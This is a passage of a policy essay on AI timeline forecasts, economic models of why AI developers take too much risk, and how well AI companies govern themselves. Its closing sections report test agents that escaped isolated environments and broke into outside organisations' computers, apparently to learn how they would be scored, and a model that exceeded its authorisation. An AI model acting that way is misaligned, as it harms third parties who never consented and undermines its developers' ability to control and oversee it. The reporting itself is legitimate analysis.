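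The milestones are hard to tie to something measurable. The group first used METR's horizons, which meant deciding how long a horizon an automated coder needs. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one, at 80% success, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He assumed that horizons double every four months, so this change alone moved his forecast about six months earlier. By August the group was unsure whether any finite horizon would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

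The model's forecast also depends on how much the doublings speed up. An AI that could do everything a human can would presumably have an infinite horizon, so at some point each doubling should take less time than the last. METR (2026) warned in January that the AI Futures model is highly sensitive to the rate of this speed-up and that little data exists to settle it. In an invented example, the next doubling takes 130.8 days and each later one takes 5% less time than the one before. The doublings add up to 2,616 days, so the horizon becomes infinite in about seven years. If each takes 20% less time, this happens in less than two years. Yet the two versions reach the working month only about 70 days apart, so it would be hard to distinguish them using measurements up to that point.

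### Is the acceleration feeding itself?

Two months after Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in its pace of progress, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found something close to one. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at the company and used its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

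Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the uncertainty in that estimate. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave speed-ups of anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Outsiders can't check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

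Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Such estimates are weak evidence, and in May METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a similar survey, partly because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers. But even if the true figure were much lower, it would still exceed the increase in the company's overall pace, which had only about doubled. Something, perhaps the supply of chips for experiments or the time people need to review results, was preventing much of the individual gain from speeding up the company's work.

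In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) took METR's findings to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. Its simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Its full model gives February 2027 when limited to simulated futures that match the 1.7 figure.

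That February date deserves little weight. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. Keeping only the futures that match the speed-up means basing the forecast on rare outcomes from a model that has just failed, and the group had not worked out why it failed. The simpler extrapolations don't have this problem, though several of them rely on self-reports or on Anthropic's own ratings.

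AI can contribute a great deal to research without the process becoming self-sustaining. Suppose each generation of models makes research twice as fast. If each generation takes one and a half times as much work to create as the last, it arrives in three-quarters of the time. If it takes two and a half times as much work, it takes longer to arrive than the last, however much of the work AI does. Progress therefore accelerates only if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems.

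According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, which favours the faster view, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Other findings favour a slower view. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and cautioned that it may not extend to other fields.

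There is good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, but not enough to show that the speed-up is causing further speed-ups. A year of faster progress could also be a single jump, like those a new training method produces. Several more quarters of rising pace, without matching growth in chips or staff, would be much harder to explain as a single jump.

### Asking people

Surveys collect judgments, so they don't need a model. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for the research group AI Impacts. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The date had been 2060 a year earlier. The equivalent date for automating every occupation, which sounds like almost the same thing, was 2116. The 69-year gap between such similar questions suggests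 that many respondents had no settled view.

The Forecasting Research Institute questions both experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert put AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047. AGI here meant AI that could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Half of that 80% falls by 2050, so the experts' answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by then.

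In July 2026, the community on the forecasting site Metaculus estimated that "weakly general AI" would arrive in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. The later milestone requires, among other things, a system that can assemble a model car from instructions, so a delay in robotics could postpone it even if AI had already taken over most office work.

| Source | What has to happen | Forecast | Assumption |
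|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI replaces a company's AI researchers | Likely in 2027 | No major deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | No major deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system, including robotics | October 2032 | None |
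| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI beats strong professionals in all desk jobs | 2047 | Happens before 2100 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 | Happens before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI does every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | No major disruption to science |

The spread is partly explained by differences in definitions and in when the forecasts were made, as only the AI Futures forecasts came after METR's November assessment. But these differences can't explain all of it. AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would easily meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, and the AI Futures forecasters think such AI could exist about twenty years before the institute's median expert expects AGI.

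The forecasts of earlier arrival are also not fully independent of one another. Many of the people who shortened their timelines in November were reacting to the same redacted report, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes their community as small. Some were more cautious than others. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warned against treating superintelligence that year as the default.

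### The record so far

Forecasts of the past two years have been both too fast and too slow. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was too fast at first about the benchmark. Its steepest curve had the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 reached 25 minutes that August. But if METR is right, the scenario was too slow about its main concern, how much AI speeds up research. By November 2026, its authors calculated that this speedup was five months ahead of the scenario.

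The forecasts that missed in 2026 mostly underestimated the pace of progress. In January Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, gave a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below about 15 hours. Three weeks later Anthropic released Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at around 12 hours. In March Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast had been much too conservative, though the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

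Another inaccurate forecast concerned problems that models solve without first writing out their reasoning. Based on data up to April 2026, it predicted that the time horizon on such problems would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was probably already at 15 to 40 minutes, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. The Forecasting Research Institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

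This record makes it hard to defend a confident forecast of slow progress on benchmarks. It is much weaker evidence about 2047, because no forecast of the larger milestones has yet been proved right or wrong. Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown may never be tested under that condition, because developers paused some of their training in 2026 and could do so again.

Revenue may be the most useful trend for forecasting AI's effects on society, because customers pay only for what they think is worth having. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate early in 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. Two more years at that rate would take its annual sales from October's $81 billion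 to $8.1 trillion, roughly a quarter of US economic output. By late 2028, either that growth will have slowed sharply or the economy will have changed on a scale found only in the fastest forecasts.

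## Do private developers have reason to take too much risk?

Nobody knows whether transformative AI is two years away or thirty, but AI developers are already deciding how fast to build it. Economists have a standard argument that a company takes too much risk when other people bear part of the harm. The argument applies to AI developers more strongly for some kinds of harm than for others, and competition between developers can lead them to take even more risk.

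### Harm that a company cannot pay for

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. If a criminal buys access to a model and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, the sale harms patients who had no part in it. The usual legal remedy is liability. A developer that has to compensate the patients has a reason to prevent the attack.

Liability does not fully deter a company from risking harm that exceeds its assets. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that a company cannot pay more than it owns, so it treats any larger judgment as a judgment for that amount. One of his examples is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may build a plant that it ought not to build, and may then spend too little on safety.

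In a hypothetical AI case, releasing a model early would earn a company $10 billion but carry a 2% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The company can pay at most $100 billion in damages.

Company: $10 billion − 2% × $100 billion = a gain of $8 billion

Society: $10 billion − 2% × $1,000 billion = a loss of $10 billion

The company expects to profit if the risk is below 10%, but society expects to lose if it is above 1%. Suppose that $3 billion of extra safety work would cut the risk from 2% to 0.5%.

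| Choice | Company expects | Society expects |
|---|---|---|
| Don't release early | 0 | 0 |
| Release early | +$8 billion | −$10 billion |
| Do the safety work, then release early | +$6.5 billion | +$2 billion |

The best choice for society is to do the safety work and release. The company skips the safety work, because it would pay $3 billion to save itself only $1.5 billion in expected damages.

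Shavell found the problem less severe under a negligence rule, where a company that took proper care owes nothing. In the example, this rule would raise the company's gain from the careful option to $7 billion, still less than $8 billion. A court would also have to know what proper care is, and frontier AI has no settled standard for it.

Compulsory insurance would do better, at least in theory. A fair premium for full cover would be $20 billion without the safety work and $5 billion with it, so the company would do the work. It wouldn't buy this cover voluntarily, since $18 billion of the $20 billion premium would pay for harm that it could otherwise leave to the victims. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful a company is, and to weaken it when they can't. An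 insurer would struggle to judge the quality of a laboratory's alignment research, and would also need a trillion dollars of its own to honour the policy.

The example leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a single company's incentives match society's when its share of the benefits equals its share of the harm. The company in the example bears a tenth of the harm. If customers gained $90 billion on top of its $10 billion profit, it would also receive a tenth of the benefits, and its incentives would match society's. If customers gained more, the company would be too cautious. So limited liability alone doesn't prove that a developer takes too much risk.

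The $100 billion limit may also be too low. Moran reported that Anthropic's stock-market debut in November 2026 valued it at about $2 trillion. A disaster that destroyed the company would cost its shareholders all of that, whatever the victims recovered, so they would lose a lot from a trillion-dollar accident that everyone could trace to Anthropic. But many harms are hard to trace, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is diffuse or delayed. Other harms are too large for any company to pay for. An opinion piece in Common Dreams argued in autumn 2026 that insurance and compensation funds depend on somebody being able to pay for the harm afterwards, and that nobody could pay for an existential catastrophe. Shavell's argument is therefore strongest for untraceable harms and for the very largest ones.

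### A race to be first

Rivals give a company another reason to hurry. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI.

Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

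A team receives 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who builds the safe AI, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*. Winning in place of an equally careful rival is worth *e × s*, so the expected gain is *εes/μ*. The cost is a higher chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Those have probability 1/*n*, so the cost is *ε/n*. Gain and cost balance at:

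*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

(If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.) Teams choose less safety when they have more rivals, because each is less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about the danger of its own system, while the gain from reducing safety stays the same.

Information about capabilities usually increases the risk. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to the case *μ* = 2, in which the full range of capability is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution.

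| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

*Chance of disaster*

A team that knows it is weak has to take large risks to have any chance of winning. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. Teams that don't know their own or their rivals' strength have neither motive, so they choose precautions to suit the average case.

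Both results have exceptions. When capability matters little and enmity is below its maximum, the risk is lower if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins against many competitors.

People seem to behave somewhat like the teams in the model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. They also responded to their opponent's previous move. This is evidence about volunteers in a game, who had no company, regulator or reputation to think about.

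### When everyone would rather slow down

In the race model, teams cut corners on safety even though a disaster would leave every team with nothing. Executives may therefore take too much risk even if a catastrophe would ruin them too.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, more firms make the race faster and more dangerous, and beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda told UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The model also implies that rationing chips could make the race more dangerous when there are few firms, because firms given more resources spend some of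 the extra on safety.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the gap between racing and coordination. It models three laboratories as they progress from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Going slower gives safety research more time, so each laboratory must decide how large a reduction in danger would justify another month of delay.

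Under a rule that bound all three, one more month would be worthwhile if it cut the cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger, by 0.25%. A laboratory racing on its own would want a cut of 8.3%. That figure has three parts:

- 0.25% compensates it for waiting longer for its money.
- 0.5% comes from ignoring the two-thirds of the hazard that falls on its rivals.
- 7.5% reflects the lower chance of winning the market.

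The three racing laboratories finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance. If only one laboratory slowed to that pace, the chance would fall only to 57%. Making all three devote five times as much of their computing to safety would lower it to 54%, because they would respond by racing harder.

Gan rightly calls these numbers illustrative. The 75% is a judgment from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories put half their computing into research, then chose a strength of competition that would produce this. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a race, but not that competition is that strong. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 4%, and competition for the market explains less than half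 the gap on average. If it starts below about 12%, no strength of competition produces the assumed race.

In all of these models, firms choose a speed once and stick to it, whereas real companies watch one another and adjust. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine when two firms with that preference would stop. If each sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, neither goes beyond a definite limit, because the first to stop knows that its rival will notice and stop too. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster. If each firm doubts strongly enough that the other would ever stop, that is the only equilibrium.

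*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and resume development while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high they hold back out of self-interest, without any government telling them to. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen. Holding back becomes harder to sustain if firms can hide what their internal models can do, because a firm can then build up a lead before its rival finds out.

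This result is compatible with the finding that information is dangerous because the two concern different kinds of information. In the earlier model, a team learns how strong its rival is but cannot respond to what the rival does next, so it can use the knowledge only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. A firm that can watch its rival's conduct can make its own restraint conditional on the rival's. But when trust is moderate, learning about the rival's conduct sooner can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

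The finding that high risk produces restraint is the best theoretical support for leaving companies alone, but it has two weaknesses. The firms count only their own lost profits, so a risk they consider low may be far too high for everyone else. Restraint also depends on the firms agreeing that the risk is high, and a single developer that sincerely believes otherwise could keep the race going.

### How much is being first worth?

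All the race models assume a large prize for the leader. An article in Lawfare disputes this, arguing that rivals quickly copy advances in AI and that AI products have few of the network effects that would keep a leader in front. Choi and colleagues give reasons why a lead might last: early entrants collect data from users, customers find it costly to switch, and a laboratory with better AI can build the next model faster.

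Recent history supports Lawfare's argument. Anthropic's sales were far behind OpenAI's in 2024 but ahead by October 2026. If a latecomer can overtake the market leader in two years, being first is worth less than the models assume. But AI that speeds up its own development could make the next lead much harder to overcome. Companies also decide whether to race based on the reward they expect, which may be larger than the one they would get.

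Competition can also make companies too slow. In the model by Choi and colleagues, a release shows everyone whether the technology is safe, so each company may prefer to wait for its rival to release first. As the technology gets riskier, the market moves from releasing too early to releasing too little, until the risk is so high that no company wants to release it. This assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe product, which it cannot do once it has published an AI model's weights.

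### Learning before adopting

Even without rivals, there is a case for going slowly while the dangers are unknown. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which a new technology can be adopted sector by sector and people learn over time whether it is harmful. In the model, society should adopt it gradually at first and usually speed up later.

Suppose a technology could earn $1 billion a year in each of ten sectors for twenty years. There is a 20% chance that it is harmful, in which case it would earn nothing and do $20 billion of damage in each sector before anyone could withdraw it. Using it in one sector for a year would be enough to show whether it is harmful.

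| Plan | Expected value to society | Expected value to firms that bear a tenth of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt in all ten sectors now | $120 billion | $156 billion |
| Try one sector for a year, then decide | $148.8 billion | $152.4 billion |

The trial costs $7.2 billion in expected income, because nine sectors wait a year for a technology that is probably safe. It also avoids $36 billion in expected damage. The firms would bear only $3.6 billion of that damage, so they would rather introduce the technology in every sector at once. A real case could be worse. Acemoglu and Lensman mention disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms that carry it.

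Less intuitively, the published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* finds that a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly if the damage would be large and would grow in step with the technology's productivity. A more capable model is more useful, but it also does more harm if someone misuses it. As a remedy, the paper favours a tax combined with restrictions on particular sectors, according to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*.

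Waiting is useful only if it produces information about the risks. A small trial can reveal that a diagnostic model makes mistakes, but not a danger that appears only in more capable models. Waiting also works better for deployment than for development, because keeping AI out of hospitals would not prevent a developer from losing control of a model inside its own laboratory.

### How much risk would a society accept?

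Transformative AI could make people much richer, so even a well-run society might accept some danger to get it. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) studies this choice for a single decision-maker acting on everyone's behalf, so it leaves out rivalry and liability. In this model, how much danger is worth accepting depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

A simplified version shows this dependence. Suppose people value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. Suppose also that AI would permanently multiply their consumption but might kill everyone first. The table shows the highest chance of extinction they should accept.

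| What doubling consumption is worth | Consumption rises tenfold | Consumption rises fiftyfold |
|---|---|---|
| As much as the previous doubling | 28% | 39% |
| Half as much as the previous doubling | 13% | 14% |
| A quarter as much | 8% | 8% |

In the first row, enough wealth can justify almost any risk. In the others, extra consumption soon adds little to rich people's welfare, but they could still lose their lives, so no amount of wealth justifies a risk above a certain level. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Common Dreams. He may not have meant extinction, but if he did, the wealth would justify going ahead only under the most favourable assumption in the table.

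If AI doubled the years people had left, on this reasoning they should accept up to a 50% risk of death even without any extra income, because their expected years of life would not fall. Delay also matters, because about 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7% of everyone alive, and some of them might have lived if medical AI had come sooner.

But the table compares AI now with no AI ever, and the practical choice is usually between AI now and AI a little later. Even if AI could prevent every death from the day it arrived, a year's delay would lead to the deaths of 0.7% of humanity. If that year lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, the delay would save more lives than were lost, even without counting anyone not yet born. The case for delay therefore depends on whether a year of safety research would reduce the risk that much. In Gan's model, if safety research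 produced no new knowledge, delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

### What holds companies back

The remaining defence of private control is that markets punish carelessness. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which a developer earns nothing if customers find out that it skipped precautions. Suppose skipping them makes a developer twice as fast as a careful rival, and the two share the market in proportion to speed. Unless it is found out, the careless developer gets two-thirds of the market instead of half. Ignoring the cost of precautions, skipping them is more profitable on average unless customers find out more than a quarter of the time.

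Customers would often discover a model's safety failures when they are the victims. If a model deletes its users' files, they will leave, so the developer has a strong reason to fix it. But if a model helps someone attack a third party, the developer's other customers lose nothing and may never hear about it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models why firms invest in safety, but its measure of welfare does not directly include the harm that accidents do to consumers.

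*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) asks why drug companies, which also compete to be first, rarely sacrifice safety. Doctors and patients prefer proven medicines, and insurers add to the pressure for safety. But drug companies also face strict approval rules and liability for harm. AI customers find safety much harder to judge, and in 2025 most AI products needed no approval. The drug industry's safety record is therefore a poor reason to rely on the market alone to keep AI safe.

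One of the 272 specialists surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggested that developers set up a mutual insurance company and police each other through it. Developers would be better placed than an outside insurer to judge each other's precautions, but they would also have a motive to tolerate shortcuts that they all wanted to take.

Employees may be a stronger check, since few people can build frontier models and a company that alarms them could lose them to a rival. But many of them presumably own shares, which gives them the same interest in speed as other investors.

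Moving development from companies to governments would not by itself end the race, because states compete too. The usual argument treats this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that the benefits of winning may be exaggerated and that racing makes the other side more likely to race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* stresses the shared risk that whoever builds the system loses control of it. If that risk is high enough, a country that trusts its rival to hold back is better off holding back too. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their models may apply to the United States and China. If so, the outcome would depend on whether each country could see what the other was building and whether it believed the other would ever stop.

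## How well have the companies governed themselves?

Developers know that the race gives them reasons to take too much risk, and several have tried to limit their own freedom to do so. Some have given voting power to people with no stake in the profits. Most have published rules about when they will hold a model back, and all the leading American developers have made promises to the US government. These measures are easy to keep while the safe choice is also the profitable one, so it is more useful to judge them by what companies do when safety and profit conflict.

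### Who can overrule the managers?

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 because they thought that was the most trustworthy kind of organisation to build AGI, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Its articles of incorporation commit it to making AGI benefit all of humanity and rule out "the private gain of any person" (quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*). OpenAI later added a for-profit arm to attract investors and considered freeing it from the nonprofit's control. In 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. State officials therefore helped preserve the nonprofit control that OpenAI presents as self-government.

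Since October 2025 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has appointed the directors of the for-profit company and can remove them. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release. The company is a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The law does not specify how to strike that balance, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, so a hospital that lost its computers to an AI-assisted attack could not use it against the developer.

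OpenAI's history gives some reason to doubt the foundation's power. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but the company would have had almost no staff if the employees had carried out their threat. Six months later a departing head of safety research complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

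Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. The five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in the company and can elect a majority of its board. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the seven co-founders also hold power through a single, jointly held special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. If fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the special share disappears.

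The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left. He also thinks the trust looks suited to good corporate governance but has no special strength in AI safety. The arrangement protects the founders from shareholders who want faster growth, which is valuable if the founders are cautious, but it gives outsiders much less protection against the founders' mistakes.

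### Rules the companies write for themselves

A safety framework lists the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards a developer must have before training or releasing such a model. OpenAI's framework worked roughly as designed in September 2026, when the company restricted access to GPT-6 Astra because of its cybersecurity rating.

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally included a promise in 2023 to pause development if the company's models became too capable for its safeguards. Anthropic removed that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). The new version relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. OpenAI's framework has had a comparable escape clause since April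 2025 that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards.

There is a reasonable argument for such clauses, since in Gan's race model a laboratory that slows down alone removes only part of the danger and gives up much of its chance of winning the market. But a promise to pause matters most when rivals are close, because a company is then most tempted to carry on, and Anthropic's policy no longer requires a pause in that situation. Anthropic also needed nobody's permission to change the policy. Because the framework is public, outsiders could still see which promise had been dropped and criticise the company for it.

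### Marking the promises

The Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven companies in July 2023. Eight more followed in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple became the sixteenth the next summer (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024).

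*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed, using a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

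A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence of compliance. A company could protect its weights well without disclosing how, and that secrecy may be sensible. But a government that accepts a promise to protect the weights can't distinguish that company from one that does nothing.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight independent experts graded eight developers on 35 indicators in six areas, using public material and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including Meta and xAI, received a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people. The institute is not neutral, since it organised the 2023 open letter that called for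 a pause in AI development, but its ranking of the companies is probably more reliable than the absolute grades.

OpenAI and Anthropic led these rankings, but within months, in 2026, both had to admit that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. The two scorecards depend heavily on what a company publishes, and a company can document its precautions thoroughly without being able to control its agents.

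### Agents that broke into real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing a large group of agents for hacking ability when, without being told to, they escaped their supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible, and lists the incidents that followed.

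| Developer | What its models did | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Attacked Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first |
| Anthropic | Entered the systems of three organisations | Anthropic searched 141,000 past test runs and announced the result on 30 July |
| Meta | Broke into another company | Meta announced it on 5 August and blamed a misconfigured test |
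| Google | Broke into three companies in May | Google disclosed it in September, after questions from the *Wall Street Journal* |

Anthropic later reported a fourth case (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI's agents also reached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI notified the Australian government late. On 28 September, Transluce, an AI evaluation laboratory, described agents' attempts to hack a Canadian government website. The tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce would not confidently attribute the attempts to the company.

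The cases in the table all arose from tests meant to find dangers before the public is exposed to them. The developers had given the models hacking tasks and then failed to keep the models off the internet. Being part of a test made no difference to the affected organisations, which had not agreed to take part. Some did not know they had been affected until the developer chose to look through its records.

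Incident counts are a poor basis for ranking the companies. Anthropic found its first three cases because it searched for them, and a company that never searched would have had nothing to report. KTVU's list contains no incident at xAI, which could mean that control was better, that there was less testing, or that nobody checked.

The companies deserve some credit for disclosure, since Anthropic reported its first three cases when no victim had publicly accused it. Google's four-month delay is harder to defend, and nobody outside the company knows whether it would have disclosed anything without the newspaper's inquiry.

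### Pauses and a cancelled release

OpenAI made some expensive decisions after the Hugging Face attack. In August it stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. In September it paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that relays TechCrunch, links the September pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent in training gained access to a public chatbot. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

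OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. A cancelled release is better evidence of restraint than a training pause, because everyone can see that the product is missing. But customers would have been among the first to suffer from an agent that exceeded its instructions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back.

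Anthropic more clearly acted against its own interest with its Mythos model. A model that is very good at hacking mostly endangers people who are not its developer's customers. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sharp critique of Anthropic, reports Amodei's account that the company held Mythos back from February to June. He thought Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so.

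OpenAI's pauses followed incidents, some of which happened to other people. They are evidence that the company will stop after something has gone wrong in public. Of these cases, only GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that it might stop because of an internal warning alone.

### What Anthropic told its investors

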